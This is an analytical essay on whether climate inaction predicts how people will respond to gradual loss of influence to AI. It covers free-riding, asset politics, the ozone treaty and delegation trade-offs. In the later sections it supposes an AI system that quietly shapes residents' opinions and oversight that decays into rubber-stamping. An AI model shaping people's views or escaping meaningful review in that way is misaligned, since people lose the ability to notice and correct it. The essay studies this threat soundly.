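# Where the climate analogy fails for awareness of AI-driven loss of influence

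## What the comparison between climate change and loss of influence to AI claims

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and government through the piecemeal adoption of artificial intelligence (AI), without machines ever seizing power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) sets out the hypothesis and argues that the loss could be large and effectively irreversible. Here, "loss of influence" means a decline in people's ability to steer those three systems, whether or not their living standards fall.

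Climate change is often used as a counterexample to the claim that people would notice they were losing influence to AI and stop it. Most people accept that the climate is warming and want their governments to do more about it, yet greenhouse gas emissions are at about their record level. If awareness has not been enough there, the argument goes, it will not be enough for AI. This inference depends on how similar the two cases are, and in several respects they are not very similar.

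### How people could lose influence without a takeover

Researchers who worry about catastrophic harm from AI have mostly studied deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks and new bioweapons, and sudden takeover by AI systems. Kulveit and colleagues start by asking why economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do. They argue that this is partly because people steer these systems deliberately, by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. The larger reason, they argue, is that these systems have always needed human labour and thought, and so have had to keep people fed, educated and reasonably cooperative.

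In the paper's example, a customer in a rich country can reliably buy a cup of coffee because farmers, hauliers and baristas want to earn a living, and she can pay because she earns one too. None of them has to care about her. In the United States, pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of national output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70%, so human work drives most of supply and human wants drive most of demand.

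AI may remove the need for people's work. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to tasks the machines could not do. Kulveit and colleagues follow the economists Korinek and Stiglitz in thinking that AI could compete with people across nearly all cognitive work, which would leave few such tasks to move to. They expect companies that keep people in charge of investments and purchasing to lose ground to companies that hand those decisions to faster AI systems. States face similar pressure from rival states. Culture changes too, because songs, beliefs and stories have so far needed human minds to spread, and AI systems can now write and pass them on. Economies, states and cultures could drift away from what people want even if every AI system carried out its owner's instructions.

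This is a theoretical argument, and its weakest part is the claim that dependence on human labour does more than deliberate steering to keep institutions serving people's interests. Kulveit and colleagues admit that the effect is hard to see, because nobody has ever lived in an economy without it. A critic could grant that AI will do most of the work and still expect voters to keep control of the state. Kulveit and colleagues answer that the deliberate tools themselves depend on institutions needing people: a strike has no force when the employer can replace the strikers with AI, and a boycott has little when consumers account for a shrinking share of spending. This is persuasive for strikes and boycotts but less so for voting, since people don't have to work to have a vote. For voting, the argument depends on the further claim that states have less reason to heed their citizens once they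 no longer rely on their taxes and service.

How bad the outcome would be depends on whether people stay materially well off. In relative disempowerment they do, but their influence shrinks. For example, the economy might grow fast while labour's share of income falls towards zero. Households would live comfortably on dividends or a basic income, while AI systems made more and more of the decisions about what the economy produces. In absolute disempowerment, people also lose the means to meet basic needs. AI-run businesses might outbid them for land, energy and raw materials until they could no longer afford necessities, even though measured output was high. Kulveit and colleagues think the worst version could end in human extinction, but they also count the comfortable version as an enormous loss, because people could no longer direct resources towards goals they choose.

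### What people want on climate, and what they have got

The evidence of public concern about climate change is strong. Our World in Data, a website that compiles research on global problems, reports that studies consistently find that majorities believe in climate change and think it is a problem. One of its sources, a survey that Andre and colleagues published in *Nature Climate Change* in 2024, covered nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries. Some 69% said they would give 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming, and 89% wanted their national government to do more. On average, respondents guessed that only 43% of people in their country would give the 1%, a misjudgement that may itself help explain inaction.

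People can say yes to an interviewer without giving up any money. But in a separate American sample, people who said yes to the question gave 43% more to a climate charity when they had real money to allocate. The answers are therefore related to actual giving, but they do not show that seven in ten people would accept a 1% tax, let alone vote for the politician who proposed it.

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) publishes an annual Emissions Gap Report, which compares the emissions countries are heading for with those that would meet the Paris Agreement's goals of holding warming well below 2°C and aiming for 1.5°C. The newest edition appeared on 21 October 2026, and *UNEP* (2026), an article by the climate news service Carbon Brief, gives its main figures. The world emitted the equivalent of 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025, about as much as in 2024. UNEP now regards a breach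 of 1.5°C as unavoidable. To keep the breach as small as possible and return to 1.5°C by 2100, countries would have to cut emissions from their 2025 level by 18% by 2030 and by 45% by 2035. Their current pledges, if they kept every one, would cut emissions by 5–8% by 2030 and by 11–15% by 2035, which is between a quarter and a third of the cut needed by 2035.

Countries' current policies fall short even of their pledges. According to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026), UNEP expects warming of up to 2.8°C by 2100 under current policies and 2.6°C if countries fulfil their pledges and keep up similar efforts afterwards.

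Public concern about climate change has achieved something. When governments signed the Paris Agreement a decade ago, the planet was on course for around 4°C of warming, as the newspaper Dawn noted in its coverage of the 2025 edition. Emissions grew by 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015 but have grown by only 0.8% a year since 2016, according to Carbon Brief. It is unclear how much of that improvement is due to public concern, since solar and wind power also spread faster than even optimistic forecasters expected. The improvement is also insecure. The 2025 edition projected 2.3–2.5°C of warming if pledges were met in full, according to University of Oxford's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025). The figure is now 2.6°C. NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* reports that a co-author of the new edition attributed the change to the American withdrawal from the Paris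 Agreement and to upward revisions of past emissions. Most people acknowledge the danger of climate change, but the response has been partial, late and easily reversed.

### From one case to the other

The comparison's first premise is that awareness does not guarantee an adequate response, because people know about climate change and say they want more action, yet the action has fallen far short of what the problem requires. The second premise is that loss of influence to AI resembles climate change in the ways that matter. The conclusion is that awareness will not produce an adequate response to AI.

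Climate change shows that awareness of a problem does not guarantee an adequate response, since one clear counterexample is enough to refute a guarantee. The forecast about AI is a much larger claim, and it rests entirely on the resemblance between the two cases. The forecast has no support if the climate response fell short for reasons that don't apply to AI, and it is too mild if AI has the same obstacles and others.

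In their summary, Kulveit and colleagues also ask whether people would notice what was happening and coordinate to stop it, and they answer "Not necessarily." They deny that people are certain to respond but don't predict that they will fail to, so their claim is easier to defend than the forecast from climate. Their reasoning is different too. They argue that a loss of influence in one part of society weakens people's hold on the others. For instance, citizens might try to use the state to protect their economic position, while the companies that profit from replacing them spend their growing wealth on swaying both the state and public opinion. An advocate of the gradual disempowerment thesis could drop the climate comparison and keep this argument, so showing that the comparison fails does not show that people would respond in time.

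Climate change is mainly evidence about how well people coordinate on a problem they have already noticed. Scientists measured the warming and most of the public came to accept it, but coordinating a response proved difficult. With AI, it is uncertain whether people will notice their loss of influence. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that rapid growth and apparent prosperity could mask the shift in economic power, in which case many people might never demand a response. The survey of 125 countries therefore provides little evidence about a danger that people may not notice.

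### Two ways to measure an inadequate response

People may not notice that they are losing influence to AI, so we need to distinguish two quantities that are easy to confuse in the climate case. The awareness-action gap is the response people would support, given what they now know, minus the response that governments, companies and households actually make. The shortfall is the response the problem requires, regardless of what people know, minus the actual response.

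Some invented numbers show how the two can part company. Suppose that each problem requires 100 units of response.

| | Climate change | Loss of influence to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Response the problem requires | 100 | 100 |
| Response people would support | 60 | 20 |
| Response they actually make | 20 | 10 |
| Awareness-action gap | 40 | 10 |
| Shortfall | 80 | 90 |

On these figures, the gap for AI is a quarter of the gap for climate, but the outcome is worse. A society that asks for little and gets half of it still has a large problem, even though the gap between what it asked for and what it got is small.

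The shortfall equals the gap between what people would support and what institutions deliver, plus the difference between what the problem requires and what people would support. For climate, these are 40 and 40, so half of the shortfall would disappear if institutions delivered what the public already backs. For AI, they are 10 and 80, so the same change would remove only a ninth of the shortfall, because hardly anyone is asking institutions to act.

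A widening gap between public support and the actual response can therefore be good news. Suppose the problem requires a response of 100 units, and a public information campaign raised support for action on AI from 20 units to 60 while the actual response rose from 10 to 20. The gap would grow from 10 to 40, but the shortfall in the response would fall from 90 to 80. An observer who watched only the gap would judge the campaign a failure.

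The reverse has just happened in the climate figures, though with pledges instead of public support. The gap between countries' pledges and the cuts that UNEP expects from their policies appears to have narrowed in the 2026 edition, mainly because, as the Mail & Guardian explains, UNEP stopped counting the American pledge once the United States had left the Paris Agreement. Dropping that pledge made the world look closer to keeping its promises without reducing emissions.

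UNEP's "emissions gap" is a shortfall in the sense defined here, because UNEP measures it against what the climate requires, not what people want. The survey by Andre and colleagues does not provide the 60 units in the table, because its 69% figure is a share of people, not an amount of response.

The size of a shortfall also depends on the goal. According to Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), a blog post that reproduces UNEP's summary, if countries fully carry out their pledges, including conditional ones, emissions in 2035 will still be 16 billion tonnes above the path that exceeds 1.5°C by the least, but only 6 billion tonnes above the path that stays below 2°C. Climate negotiators at least have temperature targets to argue over. Human influence has no agreed target or unit, although Kulveit and colleagues have proposed some measurable stand-ins.

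### What an analogy is good for when the cases differ

The comparison between climate change and loss of influence to AI may be useful even though the two differ this much. Researchers who compare AI with nuclear weapons and nuclear power have heard for years that the technologies are too different, because AI is general-purpose, private companies lead its development, and software is much harder to detect than uranium. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and concluded that much of their use of that history does not depend on close similarity.

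Some writers on AI borrow concepts from nuclear strategy. Cold War strategists described a balance in which neither side dared attack because both would be destroyed. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the idea to AI, where rivals might deter one another from a bid for dominance by threatening to sabotage the computing infrastructure it would need. Other writers draw warnings from nuclear history. The Baruch Plan would have placed dangerous nuclear activities under an international body, and the Soviet Union rejected it, on one reading because it looked like a way to preserve American dominance. An AI agreement that locks in one country's lead is likely to be rejected too. The early nuclear proposals also help advocates of ambitious AI schemes get a hearing, because statesmen once took equally ambitious schemes seriously. Hatz adds that a mismatch between the two cases can be instructive. Researchers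 found that methods for verifying arms control work poorly on software, so they turned towards controlling the chips on which AI runs.

Her verdict should be discounted somewhat because she selected works written to draw lessons from the nuclear case, and their authors were unlikely to report that it had taught them nothing. She also notes the standard cautions about historical precedent, that there is only one case to learn from and that it can't be rerun under other conditions. But her main point still holds, and it applies to climate change. The climate record provides terms for describing inadequate responses, and it is a good warning against assuming that an informed public will solve the problem.

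Forecasting is a more demanding use of the comparison, and Hatz's defence does not cover it. Predicting from the climate record how people will respond to a loss of influence to AI requires knowing why the climate response fell short and whether the same causes apply to AI. For example, free-riding between countries is a reason to expect failure on AI only if an adequate response to AI also needs many countries to act together.

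## Why climate concern has not produced matching action, and what each explanation assumes

Researchers disagree about what has held back action on climate change. Some blame governments that wait for other governments to pay, and others blame the companies and workers who would lose from lower emissions. Psychologists have argued that warming frightens people too little. A fourth explanation is that nobody has the authority to impose a solution, and the people with the most power benefit from the present arrangements.

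### Free-riding between countries

Suppose a country can cut its emissions at a cost of 10 units. The cut is worth 30 units to the world, because everyone gets a slightly cooler climate, but the country itself gets only 3 of them. Acting alone would leave it 7 units worse off, so it does not cut, although the world would be 20 units better off if it did.

Now suppose ten countries face this choice. One country's gain or loss depends on what the other nine do:

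| | The other nine cut | The other nine don't cut |
|---|---|---|
| This country cuts | 20 | −7 |
| This country doesn't cut | 27 | 0 |

Whatever the others do, the country is 7 better off if it doesn't cut emissions. All ten reason the same way, so each ends up with 0 instead of the 20 it would have had if all ten had cut. Economists call this free-riding. Awareness doesn't prevent it, since all ten governments may already know every figure in the table. Better climate science would change a government's mind only if it raised the estimate of that country's own share.

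An authority that could make countries pay would solve the problem. Chen and Zeckhauser, in *Collective action in an asymmetric world*, point out that a government with the power to tax and spend can easily provide a shared benefit, whereas voluntary arrangements provide far too little. No world government can tax countries for their emissions. Free-riding therefore depends on three conditions: most of the benefit of acting goes abroad, governments weigh national costs against national benefits, and nobody can compel them to act. If a country's own share of the benefit were 12 instead of 3, it would cut its emissions without waiting for others.

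Free-riding has long been the standard account of climate politics, but researchers dispute the evidence for it. The political scientists Aklin and Mildenberger (2020), in *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma*, reviewed statistics, archives and interviews with elites, and found the evidence weak for such an influential theory. They reasoned that free-riding countries would match one another's efforts and would do little without a formal agreement to restrain shirkers, and they found neither pattern. Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Global Climate Policy and Collective Action*, objected that the standard models imply neither pattern, so the absence of both is not evidence against free-riding. The figures above lend support to this objection. A country that does better by not cutting, whatever the others do, has no reason to match them, and a country with a share of 12 would act without a treaty.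 Aklin and Mildenberger (2023), in *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics*, stood by their claim.

*Learning and Free-Riding in International Climate Policymaking* (Melnick, 2025) found that countries do more when others do more. Free-riding predicts the opposite if each further cut is worth less than the one before. Among 199 countries and the European Union, a country was more likely to pass climate laws between 1990 and 2024 after a year in which the rest of the world had passed more of them. On an index that rates the strictness of environmental policy in 40 countries from 0 to 6, a country's rating was about 0.9 points higher when the average for other countries had been one point higher the year before. Melnick argues that governments learn from each other whether green policies pay off economically, and that this can outweigh the temptation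 to free-ride.

He describes these results as correlations and does not claim that one country's laws cause another's. Cheaper solar panels, for example, might prompt many countries to act at about the same time. Even if countries copy each other, they could all still be doing too little. Free-riding remains a plausible reason the total response is so small, but it doesn't explain well why some countries act and others don't.

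If the assumptions behind free-riding held for AI, governments would neglect measures whose benefits go mostly to foreigners. A country that restricted a company selling AI systems worldwide might protect people everywhere while bearing most of the lost revenue itself. But many ways of preserving influence, such as keeping human judges in courts, would mainly benefit the country that adopts them, so free-riding gives no reason to expect governments to neglect them. Competition with rival states might still deter a government by increasing the disadvantages of acting alone, but that is a different mechanism.

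### Owners with something to lose

Aklin and Mildenberger think climate politics is mainly a fight inside each country over who gains and who pays. Colgan, Green and Hale (2021), in *Asset Revaluation and the Existential Politics of Climate Change*, explain how such a fight develops. They distinguish owners of assets that cause warming, such as oil fields and cattle farms, from owners of assets that warming threatens, such as coastal property and fisheries. Both groups want policies that protect what they own.

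Valuable assets give their owners political power, because the owners can afford to lobby and because governments are reluctant to damage an important industry even when nobody lobbies them. An early win in climate politics therefore makes later wins easier for either side. A policy that cuts emissions makes oil fields worth less, which weakens their owners in the next political fight, whereas defeating the policy preserves the fields' value and their owners' power.

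In the 1980s and early 1990s, owners of fossil fuel assets had the advantage. They were few, rich and well organised, while most owners of threatened property did not know they had anything to fear. Colgan and his co-authors say that fossil fuel interests cast doubt on climate science partly to keep those owners unaware. The two sides became more evenly matched from the late 1990s, as the costs of both warming and climate policy became easier to see. By one estimate that Colgan and his co-authors cite, holding warming to 2°C could wipe out $4 trillion of investments in the fossil fuel industry alone, and the five largest private oil companies were spending over $200 million a year on climate lobbying. On the other side, investors with $22 trillion in assets wrote to the G20 governments in 2017 supporting the Paris Agreement. But in her later book *Existential Politics*, Green still regards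 the owners of green assets as fewer and politically weaker than the owners of fossil ones.

Obstruction of this kind differs from free-riding, because a free-rider is happy for other countries to cut their emissions. Saudi Arabia worked to undermine the scientific report behind the 1.5°C target, and Colgan and his co-authors argue that it did so because it wanted no country to cut, since cuts anywhere reduce demand for its oil. Communities that depend on fossil fuels can be obstructors too. In Bełchatów, a Polish town of 60,000 people whose power plants generate a fifth of the country's electricity, the coal and power company employs 8,000 people and almost everyone else depends on it indirectly. A faster end to coal threatens these residents' whole way of life, however worried they are about the climate.

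The asset theory does not predict every case. Norway is rich in oil yet relatively favourable to climate policy, which Colgan and his co-authors attribute partly to its culture and partly to its conversion of oil wealth into a more flexible investment fund. As Melnick notes, countries can fight internally over climate policy and also free-ride on each other, so evidence for one is not evidence against the other. Still, obstruction seems to better explain why countries with concerned publics often fail to adopt policies that would benefit them on balance.

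This explanation assumes that the people who stand to lose from inaction will eventually realise this, and will have enough money or votes to fight back. If that held for AI, AI companies and their investors would have the advantage in the early years, because they would know exactly what they stood to gain while most of the people losing influence would be unorganised. Opposition would then build, profession by profession, as people saw what was happening to them. Colgan and his co-authors count labour as an asset, so a translator whose skills AI had made worthless would be in much the same position as the owner of a flooded beach house. But she would find it harder to fight back than the investors with $22 trillion, because those skills would have been her main source of bargaining power.

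### A danger that people have not yet felt

In *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk*, the psychologist Weber (2006) observed that citizens were much less concerned about warming than climate scientists were. She argued that worry makes people act, that personal experience worries them more than statistics do, and that few people had yet experienced serious harm from warming.

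She supported the second claim with an experiment in which people chose between two decks of cards. Every card in one deck paid $9. In the other deck, 45 of the 50 cards paid $10 and five paid nothing, so the average was also $9. When the researchers told people what each deck contained, 72% chose the safe one. When people instead learned about the decks by drawing cards for as long as they liked, only 24% did. People who rely on experience tend to give rare bad outcomes too little weight because they have seldom experienced one recently, but they overreact for a while after one occurs. A farmer who has never lost a crop to extreme weather may underestimate that risk for the same reason.

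People dread hazards that seem catastrophic and outside their control, such as a nuclear accident. Gradual warming seems more manageable, since someone in Miami can imagine moving to Vancouver. People also discount the future steeply, so a sacrifice today can matter more to them than a much larger benefit decades later.

Worry does not reliably lead to enough action. When researchers gave Argentine farmers a forecast of bad weather, the farmers became more worried about the climate and less worried about politics, although the political risk had not changed. Weber suggests that people have a limited capacity for worry. She also describes a "single action bias", in which people do one thing about a danger, feel relieved and stop. In the early 1990s, farmers who were concerned about warming typically changed how they farmed, changed how they priced their crops or lobbied the government, but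 hardly ever did more than one of these. Stopping after one action may sometimes be sensible. Weber cites a finding that farmers with grain storage were less likely to buy crop insurance, but they may have needed it less.

Weber wrote when public concern was lower than it is now. Her argument is mainly about how much action people would support, so it does not by itself explain the gap between awareness and action. Most people now want their governments to do more, so a lack of concern cannot be the main obstacle, though many of them may not be alarmed. They also tend to underestimate how willing others are to contribute, which may hold them back too.

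Weber thought that people would eventually learn to worry as the damage grew, but possibly too late. If AI followed this pattern, people would largely ignore forecasts of disempowerment until they felt some of its effects, and would then suddenly become alarmed. They might also settle for a single visible remedy. For example, a government could require a human signature on every automated decision and consider the matter closed, while officials signed whatever the system recommended. All of this assumes that losing influence feels bad when it happens. If the loss comes with benefits, people may learn from experience to worry less.

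### Weak authority and entrenched power

Planners have used the term "wicked problems" since the 1970s for problems that have no definite solution and allow little trial and error. *Overcoming the tragedy of super wicked problems* (Levin, Cashore and colleagues, 2012) calls climate change "super wicked" because it has four further features: time is running out, the people trying to solve the problem are also causing it, no central authority controls the response, and governments delay action even though this harms their long-term interests.

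The time limit distinguishes climate change from most political disputes. Supporters of universal health care in the United States failed in 1993 and tried again under President Obama, with more success. Climate campaigners can also try again after a defeat, but the climate will have warmed by then, and some of the damage may be permanent. The free-riding explanation also relies on the lack of a central authority, but Levin and colleagues apply the idea more widely. Even a strong treaty would leave much of the work to cities, regions and industries that no single body controls.

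They compare governments to a smoker who wants to quit but doesn't trust herself to resist later in the week, so on Monday she pays someone to hide her cigarettes on Thursday. They argue that governments should adopt policies that are hard to reverse and that win more supporters over time. They prefer this to sweeping changes made all at once, because sudden, visible costs can turn people against even a well-designed policy.

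*Three Decades of Climate Mitigation* (Stoddard, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) gives a more pessimistic account of why global carbon dioxide emissions had risen by 60% since 1990. Influential industrialists, scientists and politicians understood by the late 1980s that warming was a real concern. Yet people released more carbon dioxide from fossil fuels between 1990 and 2019 (872 billion tonnes) than in the previous 240 years (804 billion tonnes). Because carbon dioxide accumulates, the delay has made the remaining task much harder. Stoddard and colleagues calculate that rich countries would now have to cut emissions by more than 10% a year to meet the Paris goals fairly, when moderate cuts would have gone a long way in 1990.

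"Three Decades of Climate Mitigation" (Stoddard et al., 2021) examines nine possible reasons why emissions have not fallen, including the fossil fuel industry, geopolitics, economic modelling, inequality and people's ideas of a good life. It finds that power plays a part in all of them. The paper counts lobbying as power, but also the ability to decide which policies are seen as realistic. For instance, a government might never consider policies to reduce energy use because its advisers' models all assume continued growth.

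This explanation is hard to test because it covers so much. If power can mean lobbying, economic doctrine or a habit of thought, someone could probably find it in any failed policy. Stoddard and colleagues also say they favoured co-authors able to criticise orthodox views, who were perhaps more likely to find fault with established power. Their history of early warning and late action is convincing, but their diagnosis is better treated as a list of obstacles than as a single cause.

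Both accounts assume that governments could act effectively if they chose to, or if someone overcame the interests that hold them back. On that assumption, several of these obstacles would also apply to AI. People who worry about losing influence use AI systems in their own work, and no world authority governs AI adoption. If the loss is irreversible, a movement that fails may not be able to try again. The response would probably be slow and partial, within limits set largely by the companies and governments that gain most from AI. Modest laws passed early, while they could still attract defenders, might accomplish more than ambitious laws passed later.

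### Why the ozone treaty succeeded

Public awareness and international rivalry do not fully explain why climate concern has not produced matching action, because the world did protect the ozone layer, and that problem looked much like climate change. The ozone layer is a part of the upper atmosphere that blocks ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer, and industrial chemicals were destroying it. Sunstein (2007) observes in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* that many countries contributed to both problems, that both seemed to call for international agreements, and that in both cases the present generation would pay largely for the benefit of later ones.

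Yet in September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which restricted the chemicals, and the US Senate approved it unanimously the following March. Grundmann (2012), in *Ozone Histories of Convenience*, notes that it is commonly regarded as the only successful treaty on a global environmental risk. President Reagan praised it as a milestone for human health. But the Senate voted 95–0 against the approach of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set emissions limits for industrialised countries, and Sunstein quotes a later presidential statement that the treaty would seriously harm the American economy.

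Sunstein, a legal scholar, argues that American leaders protected the ozone layer but rejected Kyoto because they thought only the former was worth the cost. According to Physics Today's *Does Reagan's cost–benefit thinking on ozone show the way on climate?* (2012), he later argued that Reagan thought the avoided cancers alone justified action. No general American attitude toward environmental treaties, whether enthusiastic or hostile, can explain the contrast. Orszag and Dinan (2008), in *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto*, add that Britain did the reverse, delaying action on ozone and supporting limits on greenhouse gases.

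The ozone treaty was affordable in large part because manufacturers had substitutes for the harmful chemicals or could expect to develop them. Legal Planet's *Climate Change, Ozone Depletion, and the New York Times* (2019), an article on an environmental law blog, argues that the benefits so far exceeded the costs that rich countries could in effect pay poorer ones not to build up industries based on the old chemicals. Climate change offers less scope for such a deal, because its likely victims are relatively poor and can't afford to pay the rich emitters to stop. Substitutes probably also weakened obstruction, since a company that can sell the replacement has much less to lose than one whose only asset is an oil field.

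In the free-riding example, a country refuses to pay 10 to gain 3. If a substitute reduced the cost to 2, the same country would act alone, even if public concern and other countries' behaviour stayed the same. The example also explains how Sunstein could say in 2012 that a sensible climate agreement would be worth far more than it cost, although countries had failed to make one. The world would gain 30 for a cost of 10, but the country paying that cost would gain only 3.

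The environmental lawyer Magraw (2008) objected that Sunstein underrated how many more activities cause climate change than ozone depletion, and doubted that cost-benefit analysis could be meaningfully applied to climate change. Farming, heating, transport and steelmaking all produce greenhouse gases, whereas only a fairly small set of products contained ozone-destroying chemicals. His first point partly supports Sunstein, since a problem with so many sources is more expensive to solve. His second is a fair warning against reducing national decisions to cost-benefit calculations. Ozone is a single success, so we can't tell from it which of its advantages mattered most.

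The AI equivalent of a substitute would be a way to get most of the benefits while people kept making the important decisions. If companies could do this cheaply, a few powerful countries might require it and help others to follow. If Kulveit and colleagues are right that keeping people in charge would put companies at a competitive disadvantage, AI resembles climate change more than ozone depletion, at least until someone finds a cheaper way to do it.

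### What the climate explanations take for granted

The climate explanations differ about who is to blame, but they all assume that people recognise warming as harmful, at least once they have encountered it. The free-riding country sees a cooler climate as a benefit but declines to pay for it. The owners of coastal property were slow to see the danger, but they recognise a flooded house as a loss. Loss of influence may be different, because people might welcome it if it comes with higher incomes and better services.

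The explanations also assume, to varying degrees, that people can estimate the harm. A government needs some estimate of its own share before it can decide whether to free-ride, and an investor needs one to decide whether to lobby for or against climate policy. Sunstein's comparison of costs and benefits also requires such estimates. Temperature gives people a common starting point, even when they disagree about how much damage each extra degree will do. Weber's explanation depends least on estimates, since she thinks people respond more to experience than to figures.

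Finally, all of these explanations assume that institutions remain able to act. Oil companies lobby parliaments because parliaments can pass laws that hurt them. The smoker can pay someone to hide her cigarettes because on Monday she still controls her money and her plans. Climate change can strain institutions, and Colgan and his co-authors expect economic damage from warming to make international cooperation harder. But warming does not directly reduce citizens' control over their government, whereas with AI that reduction is part of the harm. A country that delays its climate policy by ten years faces a harder task with roughly the same powers, but one that delays its response to AI might also have lost some of the powers it needed.

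## Loss of influence that arrives with benefits

One reason to expect a weaker response to AI-driven loss of influence than to climate change is that people who are losing influence to AI may be enjoying the results. Handing a decision to an AI system usually makes life easier that same day. For example, a company pays less for its supplies, or a tired parent no longer has to write a difficult message. Climate damage, such as a flooded home, hurts people when it happens, so it eventually creates pressure for action.

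### Warming came with benefits too

In both climate change and AI-driven loss of influence, the benefits come immediately and the harm comes later. Coal and oil heated homes and moved goods as soon as people burned them, while most of the damage came decades later, much of it to other people.

Warming itself pleased many people at first. Egan and Mullin (2016), in *Recent improvement and projected worsening of weather in the United States*, found that about 80% of US residents lived in counties where the weather had become more pleasant between 1974 and 2013. Their index rewarded mild winters and penalized hot, humid summers, according to Science News' *U.S. weather has gotten more pleasant, but will soon worsen*. Winters had warmed a good deal, and summers had not yet become much worse. Egan told Climate Central (2016) that Americans were feeling the change at times of year when they welcome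 warmer days. In Truthdig's *These Days of Mild U.S. Weather Will Not Last*, Mullin calls recent weather "a poor source of motivation" for people to demand climate policies.

Her remark goes further than the study, which measured the weather but not what people asked of their politicians. Someone who has enjoyed a run of mild winters can also still lose a house to a wildfire. But the study does show that a growing danger can be pleasant to live with day to day for forty years.

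The agreeable phase could last longer with AI than with climate change. Egan and Mullin projected that 88% of Americans would have noticeably worse weather by 2100. The warming that made winters mild will also make summers hot, so the benefit eventually runs out. But in relative disempowerment by AI, where people stay well off while their influence shrinks, services and incomes could keep improving for as long as the loss continued. Daily life would get worse only in absolute disempowerment, and by then people might have few means of responding.

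### Getting the benefit without giving up the decision

A kettle boils just as well on electricity from a wind turbine as on electricity from coal, so engineers can remove the emissions and the household still gets its hot water. Delegation, which means letting an AI system make or shape a decision that a person would otherwise have made, seems to be different because the benefit and the loss of influence come from the same act. A manager who lets an AI system choose suppliers saves the hours she would have spent choosing. To keep the decision, she would have to spend those hours reading the bids herself.

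This is a better argument than the simple contrast, but it doesn't apply to every use of AI. AI can augment people, by helping them do more while they still make the decisions, or displace them, by making the decisions instead. Suppose a caseworker in a benefits office decides 20 claims a day. An AI system that gathers the documents and points out missing evidence lets her decide 40. If the system makes the decisions and she only signs them, the office gets through 1,000. The office can gain the first 20 extra claims while she still judges every one, but it can gain the other 960 only if she stops judging. A rule that a person must decide every claim would keep the first improvement but give up 98% of the total gain.

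Whether people can gain a benefit from AI without losing influence depends on the benefit. They can easily keep their influence when AI gives them better information, because they can take advice and still choose. Keeping it is much harder when the benefit is speed and decisions come faster than a person can read them. It is impossible when the benefit is relief from having to decide, and no future invention will change that, because a person can't avoid a decision and also make it.

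Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, give an example of a benefit that people can only partly separate from the loss of influence. Someone cares about a forest that developers want to clear, but she is short of time and asks an AI system to draft her comment to the authorities. If she reads and corrects the draft, she saves some time and keeps her say. Sending it unread saves more time, but the comment may not express her view. They also point out that people can hand over some things without losing influence. A sailor who forgets how to navigate by the stars because he has satellite navigation still chooses where to sail.

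Clean energy was not always a practical substitute for fossil fuels either. Countries could in principle produce energy without emissions long before solar and wind power became cheap enough for most of them to do it. AI developers might similarly make human control more practical. In the benefits office, the system could decide the routine claims and send the 40 most contentious claims to the caseworker each day. She would make the decisions that most needed judgement, and the office would still get through 1,000 claims.

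This would be a large improvement, but the system would then decide which decisions she saw. If it wrongly treated a group of claims as routine, she would have no reason to look at them. She could check a random sample, which would take some time and catch common errors but probably not rare ones. Competitors who skipped the checks could also pressure her employer to drop them. The separability argument is therefore strong for large volumes of fast decisions and weak for advice. Better tools could narrow the range of cases where it is strong, but not eliminate it.

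### Why people miss influence only when they try to use it

Influence is the ability to change what happens, so people have no reason to use it while they like what is happening, and they can't tell from good results whether they still have it. A parent whose town lets an AI system assign school places may get her first choice for her first two children. When the system sends her youngest across town, she appeals and learns that appeals no longer work. People hit by a flood, by contrast, notice it whether or not they try to change anything.

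Some invented figures show how this can mislead people. Suppose a town gains 10 units a year from cheaper and faster services by delegating a set of public decisions to an AI system. In a year when residents disagree with the system on something important, they lose 100 units because they cannot overrule it. The expected net benefit in any year is 10 minus 100 times the chance of such a disagreement.

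| Yearly chance of disagreement | Expected yearly cost | Expected yearly net | Years in 20 that feel like a gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | +5 | 19 |
| 10% | 10 | 0 | 18 |
| 15% | 15 | −5 | 17 |

The bargain is good for the town at 5% and bad at 15%. Even at 15%, though, 17 years in 20 feel like a gain of 10. The residents also can't easily tell which risk they face. If the years are independent, the chance that the first five all go well is 77% at the lower risk and 44% at the higher one. Five good years would therefore be weak evidence that the bargain was good, though most residents would probably take them as proof.

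The residents are like the people in Weber's card experiment who learned by drawing cards and mostly preferred the deck with rare bad cards. Using AI may have a similar effect. In Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*, one of the researchers behind a survey of 5,154 US adults says using AI seems to raise people's confidence much faster than their knowledge.

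The result depends on how much is lost in a bad year. If the loss were 20 instead of 100, delegation would be worth having at any of the three risks. The argument is therefore weak for bus timetables, where a disagreement makes a few people wait longer. It matters more for decisions such as whether to go to war, where people might rarely want to overrule a system but would care very much when they did.

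The example also treats the chance of disagreement as fixed. It might rise if Kulveit and colleagues are right that institutions would drift away from what people want once they no longer needed people's work. It might also fall for a bad reason. If an AI system gradually shaped residents' opinions, they would have fewer disagreements and feel well served every year. Climate change has no counterpart to this, because warming does not make people want the harm it causes.

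On the other hand, Weber found that people tend to overreact for a while after a rare bad outcome. The first serious disagreement might provoke a strong demand for change, so the good years may only delay a response. Whether the delay matters depends on whether residents can still take the decisions back.

### How people rate conversations in which they hand over judgement

Researchers can observe individuals who delegate personal decisions to AI, though they can't yet observe a society that has delegated most of its important ones. Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the paper's four authors work at Anthropic, and the other two helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

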